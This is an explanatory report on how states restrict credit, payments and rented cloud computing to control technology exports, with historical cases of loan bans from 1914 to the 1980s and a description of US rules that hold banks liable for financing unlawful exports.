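# Restricting Credit, Cloud Services and Payments to Control the Spread of Technology

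## How technology exports are paid for and controlled

An export control is a rule that forbids anyone to send a listed item to a particular country, user or use without a government licence. Governments have long used such rules to slow the spread of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses. Buyers often borrow money to pay for exports, and banks carry the payment. A buyer of computing may never receive a machine, because a cloud company (a firm that rents out computers over a network) keeps it in a data centre and sells time on it. A state can therefore ban the goods, restrict the rental, or forbid loans and guarantees whether or not the goods stay legal. It can also close the payment channel, the chain of banks and messages through which the buyer's money reaches the seller.

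### From order to payment

Suppose a data-centre company in Chile orders $100 million of servers from a manufacturer in Texas. The manufacturer does not want to ship the servers before it is paid because, as the US International Trade Administration's guide *Methods of Payment* puts it, "For exporters, any sale is a gift until payment is received." The buyer does not want to pay before the servers arrive, because it could lose its money if they never do.

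If the Chilean company pays cash in advance, it carries all the risk. If it buys on open account, the Texas manufacturer ships first and payment is due 30, 60 or 90 days later, so the manufacturer carries the risk and is in effect making a short loan. Foreign buyers often press for these terms, according to the International Trade Administration, and an exporter who refuses them may lose the sale to one who accepts.

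A letter of credit sits between the two. The buyer's bank promises to pay once the manufacturer presents the documents listed in the letter, typically an invoice and proof of shipment. The manufacturer then has to trust only the bank, not a stranger in Santiago. The bank never inspects the goods. Article 5 of the standard rules for these letters, issued by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), provides that banks deal with documents and not with the goods behind them.

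None of this helps much if the servers will take years to earn back their price, because the buyer then needs a longer loan, and a commercial bank may not want to lend for years to a foreign company it hardly knows. Export credit agencies, which exist largely to fill this gap, are public bodies that lend to foreign buyers, or insure or guarantee other lenders' loans to them, to help their own country's exporters make the sale. The American one is the Export-Import Bank, or EXIM. Its *How Can Loan Guarantees Help U.S. Businesses?* describes a scheme under which the Chilean company would put down 15 percent, or $15 million. A commercial bank would lend the other $85 million, generally for up to ten years, and EXIM would promise to repay the bank if the borrower did not, whether because of a business failure or a political event such as a war. The manufacturer would be paid at shipment.

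EXIM launched a programme for servers of this kind in May 2026. It was first called ExportAI and has since been renamed ExportSI, because the US government now says "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence". According to EXIM, the programme offers guarantees and direct loans for chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems. Alper and Nellis, in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing*, reported that the Commerce Department would have to approve the licences for sensitive chips before EXIM could sign a financing deal.

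The $15 million down payment still has to get from Chile to Texas, and so does every later repayment of the loan. The buyer's bank and the manufacturer's bank probably hold no accounts with each other. They rely on a third bank, say in New York, where both do. An account that one bank holds at another in order to pay in a foreign currency is a correspondent account, and CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a committee of central banks, traces a payment through one:

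1. The Chilean bank takes the $15 million out of the buyer's account.
2. It sends the New York bank a message with instructions to pay.
3. The New York bank subtracts $15 million from the Chilean bank's account on its own books and adds it to the Texan bank's account. If the Texan bank has no account there, the New York bank sends the money through a payment system to which both belong.
4. The Texan bank learns of this by another message and credits the manufacturer.

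No dollars have left the United States at any point. They were in New York already, and their owner changed.

The messages in this chain mostly travel over Swift, a Belgian cooperative that banks founded in 1973 to replace the telex. By the end of 2020 it connected more than 11,500 institutions in 200 countries, according to Wong and Nelson's report for the US Congress, *International Financial Messaging Systems* (2021). Swift does not clear or settle payments. Settlement, the change in who owns the money, happens on the books of correspondent banks and in systems such as CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) show 42 participants moving about $2 trillion on an average business day in 2025.

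Disconnecting a bank from Swift is different from closing its dollar account, though people often confuse the two. If Swift disconnects a Chilean bank, the bank still owns its dollars in New York and can try to send instructions another way, more slowly and with more room for error. If the New York bank closes the account, the Chilean bank can still send messages but has no dollars there to move. Different governments also control the two measures. Swift follows Belgian and EU law, and it disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks from 2022, with the latest round in July 2025, because EU regulations required it to. The New York account falls under American law.

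### Licences and sanctions

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences for civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the European Union, member states' authorities issue most such licences, and in China the Ministry of Commerce does.

The United States has controlled exports of the most advanced chips, and of computers containing them, since 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. If the Chilean company had a Chinese parent, the Texan manufacturer would need a licence even though the servers were going to Santiago. This rule has applied since November 2023, and the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding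 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated it in May 2026. It also covers companies with parents in Macau and the other countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the list of places under a US arms embargo.

An export licence can come with conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows exporters to sell certain chips to China, but total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must also check its own customers rigorously so that no barred party uses the chips over a network.

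Sanctions target people and companies. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists those whose assets it has blocked. Primary sanctions apply to the sanctioning country's own people and institutions. Americans and American institutions may not deal with anyone on the list and face civil or criminal cases if they do (Mondaq, *OFAC expands reach over foreign financial institutions*). Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealings that break no law of their own country.

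A December 2023 executive order lets the US Treasury penalise foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can freeze such a bank's assets or forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for it. Protiviti's *Ten things foreign financial institutions should know about Executive Order 14114* describes the second penalty as effectively freezing the bank out of the dollar market. A bank in a third country that takes a payment for a blocked Russian arms supplier could therefore lose its dollar business, even if the payment was legal at home. Export law also restricts financing, as General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to finance an item while knowing of an export violation.

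### Chips, clusters and rented computing

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, and running an AI model consists mostly of these operations. Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers in small steps, using large amounts of text or other data. Both the speed and the number of chips matter for training.

US regulators measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That puts one H100 at about 16,000 TPP, or 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

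The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One H100 would need 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to perform that many. With 750 H100s, the run would take about five months if no chip ever sat idle. In practice chips do sit idle, because each holds only part of the work and has to exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. The chips therefore have to be joined by very fast connections into what engineers call a cluster. The same 750 chips scattered over 750 offices would be close to useless for such a run. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, treats large clusters as necessary for training the most advanced models. Twelve million TPP is near the bottom of what could count as large compute, meaning enough chips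 working together to train or run a leading model. The biggest developers use far more.

Few organisations want to own such a thing. They can instead rent time on chips that a cloud company has bought and installed. The customer can log in from anywhere, upload data and a program, and download the result, which may be a finished model. It can pay by the hour or commit to a block of capacity for months or years. Some customers pay in advance, but when a customer pays after use, the cloud company is extending credit, much as the Texan manufacturer did on open account.

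WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines remote access as using the power of chips in someone else's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. BIS had for years advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the result was that by the mid-2020s companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. A US rule of November 2026 now regulates the service itself, requiring a licence when a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP.

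### Five conditions for a restriction on money

A ban on exporting goods is weak when the buyer only needs to use a machine in another country. Restricting credit and payments could address this weakness, since the customer must pay somehow, but whether it works depends on five conditions.

The first is *need*, meaning that the buyer must depend on outsiders for a loan, an account or the passage of a payment. The Chilean company in the example depends on them for all three. A company with $100 million in the bank can ignore a ban on lending, though it still has to get the money to Texas. Renting further reduces the need for credit, because a customer can pay for this month's computing out of this month's income. Whoever built the data centre does the heavy borrowing instead. A ban that covers only banks also misses credit from the seller, such as when it gives the buyer 90 days to pay.

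The restricting state also needs *reach*, meaning that the outsiders must be few enough, and exposed enough to that state, that they will obey. Dollar payments meet this condition unusually well. The dollar is the most common currency for invoices worldwide, and even two firms in the same foreign country that pay each other in dollars need an agent with access to the US payment system, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Payments without borders*. In 2016, CPMI found signs that dollar correspondent business was becoming concentrated in American banks as others withdrew. Lending has no comparable bottleneck, since any bank with spare money can lend in any currency. For rented computing, the exposure may come through the hardware instead. A data centre in Malaysia that wants more American chips has a reason to obey Washington whatever currency its customers pay in.

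A bank's willingness to obey restrictions is no use unless it can tell a restricted deal from a permitted one, and banks are badly placed to do so. A payment message carries names, an amount and some details of the transaction, and Swift does not monitor what its users send. Under a letter of credit, the bank sees only documents. A correspondent bank is even further removed from the deal, because the buyer is its customer's customer, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, does not routinely require it to check such people. Banks let forbidden payments through because they look like any other. CPMI found that banks have also dropped whole groups of foreign clients because they could not get enough information to judge the risk, and many of those clients had presumably done nothing wrong.

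The fourth condition is that the buyer has *no cheap substitute*, where "cheap" is relative to the value of what the buyer wants. If using a smaller bank and another currency adds 1 percent to a $100 million order, the extra $1 million probably won't stop the buyer. There are many alternative sources of credit. EXIM is one of 117 export credit agencies in 90 countries, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). There are fewer alternatives for payments, but they are growing. Wong and Nelson describe messaging systems that China and Russia have built for themselves and plan to link. The substitute may also be a different product, such as a less powerful chip that nobody restricts.

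The last consideration is *cost*, which the restricting state has to be able to bear. Some of it falls on that state's own exporters, as EXIM's recent history shows. Congress let the agency's authority lapse in mid-2015, and for most of the next four years its board had too few members to approve large deals. American companies that relied on it saw their global sales fall by 18 percent between 2015 and 2019, according to a Stanford study that The National cites, mainly because they exported less, even though nobody had banned their goods. The figure measures the sellers' losses and may overstate how much technology foreign buyers went without, because some of them may well have bought similar equipment from a German or Chinese supplier whose own agency was still lending.

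## Banning loans while goods may still be sold

A pure financing ban forbids the loan but leaves the sale lawful. If a government imposed one on the Chilean company that wants $100 million of servers from Texas, a bank could not legally lend it the money, but the company could still pay the full $100 million itself and the manufacturer could ship the next day.

A goods ban keeps the servers in Texas even if the buyer can pay cash. An asset freeze locks up money the buyer already has, so the Chilean company could not spend the dollars it holds in New York on servers or anything else. A pure financing ban does not freeze that account. The limits that the United States and the European Union put on new long-term lending to large Russian banks and oil companies in 2014 were of this type, since those firms kept their money and could still pay for most goods.

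### What a missing loan costs the buyer

In this invented example, a buyer borrows $100 million for equipment and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments. At an interest rate r, each instalment is $100 million × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5). At 7 percent, which might be the rate on a loan with a government guarantee, the buyer pays about $24.4 million a year. If a ban removes this lender and the next one, which has no guarantee, charges 15 percent, the instalment rises to about $29.8 million. At 7 percent, that instalment would repay a loan of about $122 million, so losing the cheaper loan raises the buyer's yearly payment as much as a 22 percent price rise would.

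A price rise of that size stops only some purchases. If the equipment will earn $27 million a year, it is worth buying at 7 percent interest but not at 15. If it will earn $40 million, it is worth buying at either rate. The seller may also save the sale by cutting its price to about $82 million, which brings the yearly instalment at 15 percent back to $24.4 million. The buyer then pays no more than before, and the exporter bears the cost of the ban.

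All this assumes that the buyer needs a loan. A buyer with $500 million in the bank, earning 4 percent, can pay the $100 million outright. Spread over the same five years, the price plus the lost interest comes to about $22.5 million a year. That is less than the instalment on the 7 percent loan, so the ban costs this buyer nothing. If the buyer had other projects that would earn 12 percent, it might have preferred to borrow. Using its own cash would then cost about $27.7 million a year, 14 percent more than the loan, but it could still buy.

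A buyer with $15 million that cannot borrow elsewhere at any rate can buy only $15 million of equipment. If the equipment works only as a complete set that costs more than that, the buyer can buy none, and the financing ban has the same effect as a goods ban.

A ban on loans can be anything from a minor nuisance to an embargo, depending on how much cash the buyer has. This is awkward for a state that wants to keep a technology from a particular user, because a defence ministry or state-backed company usually has more cash, or a bank more willing to lend, than a university does.

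### Loans and credits in 1914 and 1915

On 3 August 1914, as the First World War began, the Paris bank Rothschild Frères suggested by cable that J. P. Morgan & Co. of New York lend France $100 million. According to Time's *New History & Old*, a report on later Senate hearings, Morgan replied that it could not make the loan because of the state of the currency markets, and would not do so in any event without the US government's consent.

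Morgan then asked the State Department. The Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, had already told President Woodrow Wilson that money was the worst of all contrabands because it commanded everything else. On 15 August he answered publicly that loans to a nation at war were "inconsistent with the true spirit of neutrality" (The Public, 1914), and Morgan made no loan.

No law backed Bryan's opposition to the loans. According to a cable in Papers Past's *The Proposed French Loan*, the administration conceded that it could not interfere with the rights of private individuals, but thought it more humane not to supply Europe with the means to keep fighting. American firms could still sell anything, including shells, to anyone.

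Bryan (1915), in *Letter from William Jennings Bryan to the Chairman of the Senate Committee*, defended discouraging loans to warring countries while allowing arms sales to them. He argued that the president had no power to stop arms sales, and that an arms ban would affect the warring countries unequally because Britain's navy already kept most American cargoes from Germany, whereas the objection to loans applied to all of them alike. Lending abroad could also leave the US government short of money if it had to borrow. But his main worry seems to have been that Americans who bought a country's war bonds would have a financial interest in its victory, which would split the public into hostile camps. Munitions makers did not raise the same problem, since they would sell to either side.

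A 1914 editorial in Nebraska Newspapers argued, as Bryan's letter does not, that even if France spent all $100 million on American wheat, it would free another $100 million at home for war material. The argument applies to any rule that permits loans for harmless purposes, because the lender can see what its loan bought but not how the borrower used the money it saved.

By October the European governments had bought so much for cash that they were running out of dollars. The Russian ambassador asked whether his government could issue short-term Treasury notes in dollars and use them to pay American suppliers, who would sell only for cash at an American port. Robert Lansing, acting for Bryan, forwarded the request to Wilson on 20 October. Lansing wrote in *The Acting Secretary of State to President Wilson* (Office of the Historian, 1914) that the notes differed from a war loan in form, "but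 there is no doubt it is a loan".

Three days later National City Bank, the largest in the country, proposed much the same thing under another name. McRoberts, in *The Vice President of the National City Bank (Samuel McRoberts)*, told Lansing that since the war began the bank had received instructions to pay out more than $50 million for American goods. Russia had used up its cash and wanted to overdraw by about $5 million against gold in its state bank. France was offering suppliers Treasury notes, and the suppliers were asking the bank to cash them. He said that without help the orders would go to Australia, Canada and Argentina. The bank wanted to grant "short time banking credits" to European governments at war and to buy their short-term Treasury notes, without offering the notes to the public.

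Lansing's handwritten marks on this letter indicate that he used it to prepare a memorandum for Wilson the same day, and the two men discussed bank credits at 8:30 that evening. According to Time, Lansing then told the banks that the U.S. government would object to the sale of war bonds to the public, but would neither approve nor disapprove credits that banks granted directly to foreign governments to buy American goods.

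The distinction between credits and loans made some sense as an answer to Bryan's worry about partisans, since a credit from a bank does not turn thousands of small savers into supporters of France. But it did not limit what the warring countries could buy, because a credit and a loan both gave the buyer dollars immediately in return for a promise to pay later.

The sums grew quickly. That October, France arranged a $10 million credit with National City, according to Roberts's *Frank A. Vanderlip and the National City Bank*. Morgan's partners, who had obeyed Bryan in August, were indignant that a rival was taking the business, and National City let them have half. By December, National City had opened a $5 million credit for Russia. In March 1915, National City, Morgan and First National told the State Department that they were placing $50 million of one-year French Treasury notes, according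 to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*.

Benjamin Strong Jr., head of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, estimated in a letter to the Treasury Secretary (*Benjamin Strong Jr. to William G. McAdoo*, 1915) that foreign governments had borrowed more than $300 million in the United States since the outbreak of war. Lenders had advertised the loans to France, Germany and Canada for public subscription, so the distinction Lansing had drawn between bankers and the public less than a year earlier also no longer held.

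Even this was too little. The pound normally stood at about $4.86 and had slipped to $4.80 by early 1915, according to *The First Year of War*, a chapter in a history of wartime diplomacy. Strong put it at $4.51 on 1 September. British buyers were then paying 7 percent extra for dollars, French buyers 16 percent and Russian buyers 33 percent.

Strong also predicted that without further loans the Allies would keep buying munitions, food, motors and horses, and would cut back on ordinary American exports that they could do without. This is a general problem with financing bans, because a buyer short of money gives up the purchases it values least, and these are unlikely to include the technology that worries the restricting state.

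McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, urged Wilson in August to permit a large public loan. He thought insisting on payment in gold would exhaust the reserves of America's best customers and end their trade. Lansing, who had become Secretary of State after Bryan resigned in June, agreed that conditions had changed. In *President Wilson to the Secretary of State*, Wilson (1915) replied on 26 August that the government should say it "would take no action either for or against such a transaction". Lansing was to convey this orally and put nothing in writing. When the subject came up again in September, Wilson thought an oral discussion would again be enough.

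The Anglo-French loan followed in October 1915. It was a $500 million public bond issue, the kind the government had said a year earlier it would oppose. Buyers could get bonds as small as $100 and pay in instalments, and The Spectator reported that the selling syndicate would draw members from all parts of the country. According to the economics text *International trade*, Morgan used the proceeds to pay for American goods that the two governments had bought or were about to buy. Three similar Allied loans came in 1916 and early 1917.

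Bryan's rule fell in stages, as bankers called the debt an overdraft, then a credit, then a Treasury note, and officials accepted each name. Wilson abandoned it just when it would have started to matter, more because of the damage it would have caused than because of the new names. In August 1914 the Allies still had dollars, so the rule had little effect on them. By the summer of 1915 they had nearly run out. In Roberts's judgement, enforcing the rule firmly might then have brought down the Allied war effort, because about 40 percent of its supplies were coming from North America by 1916. It would also have ended an American export boom.

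The State Department continued to follow the old policy in form. It told the American ambassador in Petrograd that it could not forward messages to National City's president if they concerned Russian government loans, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Russia (Francis)*. National City still lent Russia $50 million in June 1916. In 1925 the Department had no opinion on a $50 million "banking credit" to Italian banks but would have objected to a public loan to Italy, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to Mr. Thomas W. Lamont* (1925).

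### Loan bans become law

In 1925 Washington still had no legal power over foreign loans, though bankers usually took its advice, according to Papers Past's *Proposed New Loans*. The Johnson Act of 1934, sponsored by Senator Hiram Johnson of California, made it a crime for private Americans to lend to foreign governments that had defaulted on their debts to the United States. Most of these debts came from the First World War, and almost every European debtor except Finland had stopped paying. Johnson wanted to punish default, not restrict any particular technology, but his law blocked loans to most European governments without banning the sale of goods to them.

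Utah Digital Newspapers' *Loan Disapproved* reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau advised New York banks not to join a Dutch-led loan to the French treasury while the bill was still before Congress. In 1937 he would not even agree to let a New York bank pay the dollar interest on a French defence loan, according to the Timaru Herald's *Loan for France* (1937). Dutch bankers and buyers of French government bonds made these loans. France could still buy what it liked in the United States if it paid cash.

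The Neutrality Acts came out of Senate hearings, led by Gerald Nye, on how bankers and arms makers had profited from the First World War. Nye complained that the 1914 policy had allowed arms sales but forbidden loans, and that Wilson had then let it be "stretched", as quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. The 1935 act banned arms exports to all countries at war. The 1936 act also banned loans and credits to them, but trucks and oil remained on sale and the law did not cover civil wars, according to Spartacus Educational's *1935-1936 Neutrality Acts*.

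Congress banned credits as well as loans, which closed the gap that National City had used. But the 1936 act partly reopened it by letting the president exempt ordinary commercial credits and short-term debts of the kind normal in peacetime trade.

The 1937 act extended the rules to civil wars, as American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade* notes, and let the president put other goods on a cash-and-carry basis. Foreign buyers had to own the goods outright before they left port and carry them in non-American ships. When war broke out in 1939, Congress lifted the arms embargo and allowed weapons to be sold on the same terms. The 1939 speech *The Embargo Should Be Repealed* (ibiblio) argued that the loss of American lives, not property, had brought the country into the last war, so the law should keep citizens and ships out of danger.

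The US rules of 1939 are one of the clearest historical tests of a financing ban, because aircraft, machine tools and explosives could still be exported lawfully. According to Treasury experts in Papers Past's *War Finance*, the Johnson Act and the Neutrality Act both barred private loans to the warring countries, including Canada. The experts thought the US government itself could still lend, but saw no sign that it meant to.

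Britain and France paid with gold, dollars, and American shares that the British government took over from its own citizens. The ban slowed their buying at first, because the British Treasury held back American orders to save dollars until France collapsed in June 1940. Britain then ordered everything it could and paid until it was nearly out of money. In December 1940 Winston Churchill warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Britain would soon be unable to pay cash. Congress responded in March 1941 with Lend-Lease, under which the US government bought the goods and supplied them itself. No bank had broken the ban, but as in 1915, Washington set it aside when the ban was about to cut off a customer the US wanted to supply. Germany, the country Washington was least willing to help, had little chance to buy because Britain controlled the sea.

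### Credit for the Soviet Union

These episodes all involved private lenders, but in the 1970s Congress restricted lending by a public one, the Export-Import Bank. The bank had begun lending to Soviet buyers of American equipment in 1973. Amendments to its charter, signed in January 1975, capped new loans and guarantees for the Soviet Union at $300 million. Only $40 million of this could go towards exploring for oil, gas or coal, and nothing towards producing them. The Trade Act of 1974, signed a day earlier, also barred government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement that would have settled the matter, and the bank stopped lending to the Soviet Union altogether, so the cap had no practical effect.

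American companies with an export licence could still sell to the Soviet Union. They could even give it short credit, although the Johnson Act banned loans to governments in default and the Soviet Union counted as one because it had repudiated the debts of earlier Russian governments. In 1963, when Moscow wanted to buy American wheat, the Justice Department had decided that ordinary commercial credit tied to a particular sale was not a "loan" under the act, which was the same distinction Lansing had drawn.

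Moscow had lost long-term, cheap, government-backed credit from the United States, but other countries were happy to provide it. Britain agreed in February 1975 to a credit of £950 million, and France, Italy and Japan also made large offers. Soviet imports of Western machinery rose steeply that year, with most of the orders going to Western Europe and Japan. The American limits probably did more to move orders from American factories to European ones than to reduce what Soviet industry received.

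The United States tried to deal with this problem in 1982 by persuading its allies to restrict credit together. It was responding to a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European firms were to supply pipe and compressors, and European banks were lending the money on easy terms with their governments' backing. Moscow would repay the loans by selling gas.

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe and pressed the Europeans to cut back on credit to the Soviet Union. At a summit in Versailles in June 1982, they agreed only to be commercially prudent, and President François Mitterrand made clear that France did not feel bound to change anything. Reagan then extended the equipment ban to European firms that used American technology.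 Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies in ignoring it, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. The pipeline was carrying gas by 1984.

No American or European law had forbidden a European bank to lend for the pipeline, and the banks had no reason to give up the business. Washington did get the minimum interest rate on new official loans raised to above 12 percent in 1982, when the rich countries that coordinate export credit through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) moved the Soviet Union into the category of wealthier borrowers. With the invented numbers above, going from 7 to 12 percent raises the yearly instalment by 14 percent. That is a modest deterrent for a country expecting decades of gas revenue, and the increase came too late for the main pipeline loans.

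### The Export-Import Bank's lapse, 2015 to 2019

The Export-Import Bank's near-closure gives a better measure of how many sales are lost when loans are withdrawn. The goods stayed legal, the buyers stayed solvent, and the cause was a Senate dispute that had little to do with export performance. The cases above can't provide that measure, because war and diplomacy were changing other conditions at the same time.

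Matray, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *EXIM's Exit*, used the lapse as a natural experiment. The bank's support for exporters fell by 84 percent, while applications held steady. The researchers used records of its past loans, guarantees and insurance to identify which American products had relied on its support. They then compared exports of those products, before and after 2015, with exports of American products that had not. They also compared them with other developed countries' sales of the same products to the same destinations, so that a fall in Brazilian demand for turbines, for example, would not count as an effect of the lapse. The main remaining threat to the result is another shock that hit the same American products at the same time. This is less likely because exports of the two groups of products moved together until mid-2015, and the gap that opened then lasted until 2019.

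They estimate that exports fell by about $4.50 for every $1 of support that disappeared. The drop can be larger than the lost support because much of the credit is working capital, which covers the time between paying for materials and getting paid by the customer. A typical export needs only 20 to 25 cents of working capital per dollar of sales, so losing $1 of it can hold up $4 or $5 of sales.

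Publicly traded companies that had used the bank saw their revenue fall by 12 percent relative to other exporters. Their capital fell by 14 percent and their workforce by 10 percent. (An earlier abstract of *EXIM's Exit* put the fall in global sales at 18 percent, the figure The National quoted.) The results hold when the researchers leave out Boeing, long the bank's best-known customer. Matray and colleagues note that two earlier studies of whether the bank raises exports reached opposite conclusions.

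The losses were also uneven, as the need condition predicts. Firms that were already short of funds lost the most revenue. Exports fell most to destinations with weak courts, high perceived risk or undeveloped banks, where another lender is hardest to find. Firms with easy access to money barely changed their investment, because the cheap credit had been a windfall for them.

The $4.50 estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a financing ban would do to most buyers. The bank lends only to deals that have failed to find private financing, so the estimate describes trade that private lenders consider marginal. The multiple also does not apply to large equipment bought on long credit. If a loan covers 85 percent of a $100 million server order, cancelling the $85 million loan can directly stop at most $100 million of sales, or about $1.18 for each dollar of lending.

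The study compares American exports with other countries' exports, so it measures how far American sellers fell behind their rivals. Some of the customers the American sellers lost may have bought elsewhere. A ban that also restricted other countries' lenders could cut sales by more.

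## Holding banks liable for unlawful exports

The loan bans described so far applied even when the sale itself was legal. Another type of rule makes a bank liable only if it knowingly finances an unlawful export. Suppose the Chilean company in the earlier example had a Chinese parent, and the Texan manufacturer shipped its servers without the licence required for such a sale. A bank that financed the sale knowing the licence was missing would also break the law, but the same loan would be legal if the manufacturer had a licence.

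Making banks liable along with exporters gives the state another chance to stop illegal sales without restricting lawful ones. It also reaches buyers who do not need a loan, since they normally still have to pay through a bank. Its weakness is that it depends on what the bank knows.

### General Prohibition Ten

The main American rule for holding banks liable for unlawful exports is General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, which appears in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*.

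According to BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), the rule against knowingly financing illegal exports applies to banks regardless of their location, headquarters or nationality. Whether it applies depends on the item being exported. A bank in Dubai that has never held a dollar breaks the rule if it knowingly finances the illegal re-export of an American chip. BIS might struggle to collect a fine from such a bank, though, and foreign banks probably worry more about losing their dollar accounts under secondary sanctions.

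The item must be "subject to the EAR". This covers everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items that contain more than a small share of controlled American parts or were made with controlled American technology or tools. It also covers nearly all foreign-made microelectronics headed for Russia, Belarus or Iran, so a bank may have to know where a chip is going to tell whether the rule applies.

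The forbidden acts include selling, buying, storing, transporting, financing or otherwise servicing the item, "in whole or in part". BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also lists negotiating to further any of these acts. A bank that lends money for the item or guarantees the loan is plainly financing it. BIS advises banks to screen some payments before making them, so it also treats a bank that only passes on a payment as a possible violator.

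There must also be an export violation that "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur". Because past violations count, a bank breaks the rule if it lends against servers it knows were smuggled out of the United States two years ago. The same risk arises when a data centre changes customers. No licence exception (a standing permission to export without applying for a licence) applies.

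Finally, the bank must act with knowledge, which BIS defines to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. A loan officer who reads in an email that the servers will go on to Russia has knowledge in the ordinary sense. An officer who sees several signs of this and decides not to ask probably meets BIS's definition too. An officer who sees nothing odd probably does not, however careless the bank's procedures are.

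BIS has recently begun to use the broader part of this definition against exporters. Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on a New York University law blog, describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know. The definition has been in the regulations since 1996, according to the post.

A civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime*. For the $100 million server order, twice the value would be $200 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

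General Prohibition Seven is a narrower rule that binds only Americans and American companies. They may not finance or otherwise support work that they know will help certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or certain countries' military-intelligence services. The ban applies even if no item in the deal is subject to the EAR.

### The international standards

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also control the funds and services that support those exports, including financing and transport. Each government decides what to require of its banks and how to punish them. The resolution does not cover chips for artillery or civilian data centres.

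The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets more detailed standards and grades countries on them. Its Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has listed over weapons proliferation. In October 2020 it also began requiring governments and banks to assess their "proliferation financing" risk. But FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) defines that risk strictly as the chance that someone will breach, evade or fail to carry out those freezes. A bank can therefore meet much of the standard by screening for listed parties and their front companies, without checking what anyone shipped.

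Countries do poorly even on this narrower task. By April 2025, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 194 members, of which only 26 complied fully with Recommendation 7 and 89 complied partially or not at all. Reviewers judged that 16 percent of the countries were enforcing the freezes effectively (45 percent of FATF's own 38 members and 10 percent of the rest). The grades cover laws and institutions rather than how many shipments got through, but a buyer who can choose where to bank has reason to choose one of the weaker countries.

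FATF described four common methods of evasion: working through intermediaries, hiding who owns a company, using cryptocurrency, and exploiting shipping. It named North Korea as the most serious threat. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025, and money of that kind does not depend on any bank's willingness to lend. Iran and Russia were not under UN proliferation sanctions when the report appeared, so most of the dealings that worried Western governments fell outside the FATF standard. (UN sanctions on Iran returned that September, though Russia and China dispute their validity.)

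Investigators rely heavily on banks to alert them to cases. A bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report, a confidential description of the customer and the transactions. In the United States, banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FATF urged governments to share more information with banks because so many investigations begin with these reports.

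### What BIS asked of banks in 2024

For most of its history, General Prohibition Ten mattered mainly to exporters and shippers. In October 2024, BIS told banks for the first time how to comply with it. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said in the announcement, "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction."

BIS recommended that banks check customers, when they open an account and regularly afterwards, against the government's lists of restricted parties and public trade data on companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. It also recommended checking customers' customers where appropriate. A company on a BIS list may still have a bank account, but if it trades in items subject to the EAR, BIS wants the bank to ask it to certify that it has proper export controls of its own.

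Most of the work comes after the money has moved. BIS accepted that banks usually lack the information to judge each transaction in advance and does not expect them to try. It asked them to look back over payments for warning signs, or red flags, and named four that it regards as strong evidence of evasion:

- A customer refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or a company's ownership.
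- The name of a party matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A party shares an address with a company on certain restricted lists, or uses one that BIS has linked to a high risk of diversion.
- A payment that was due from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

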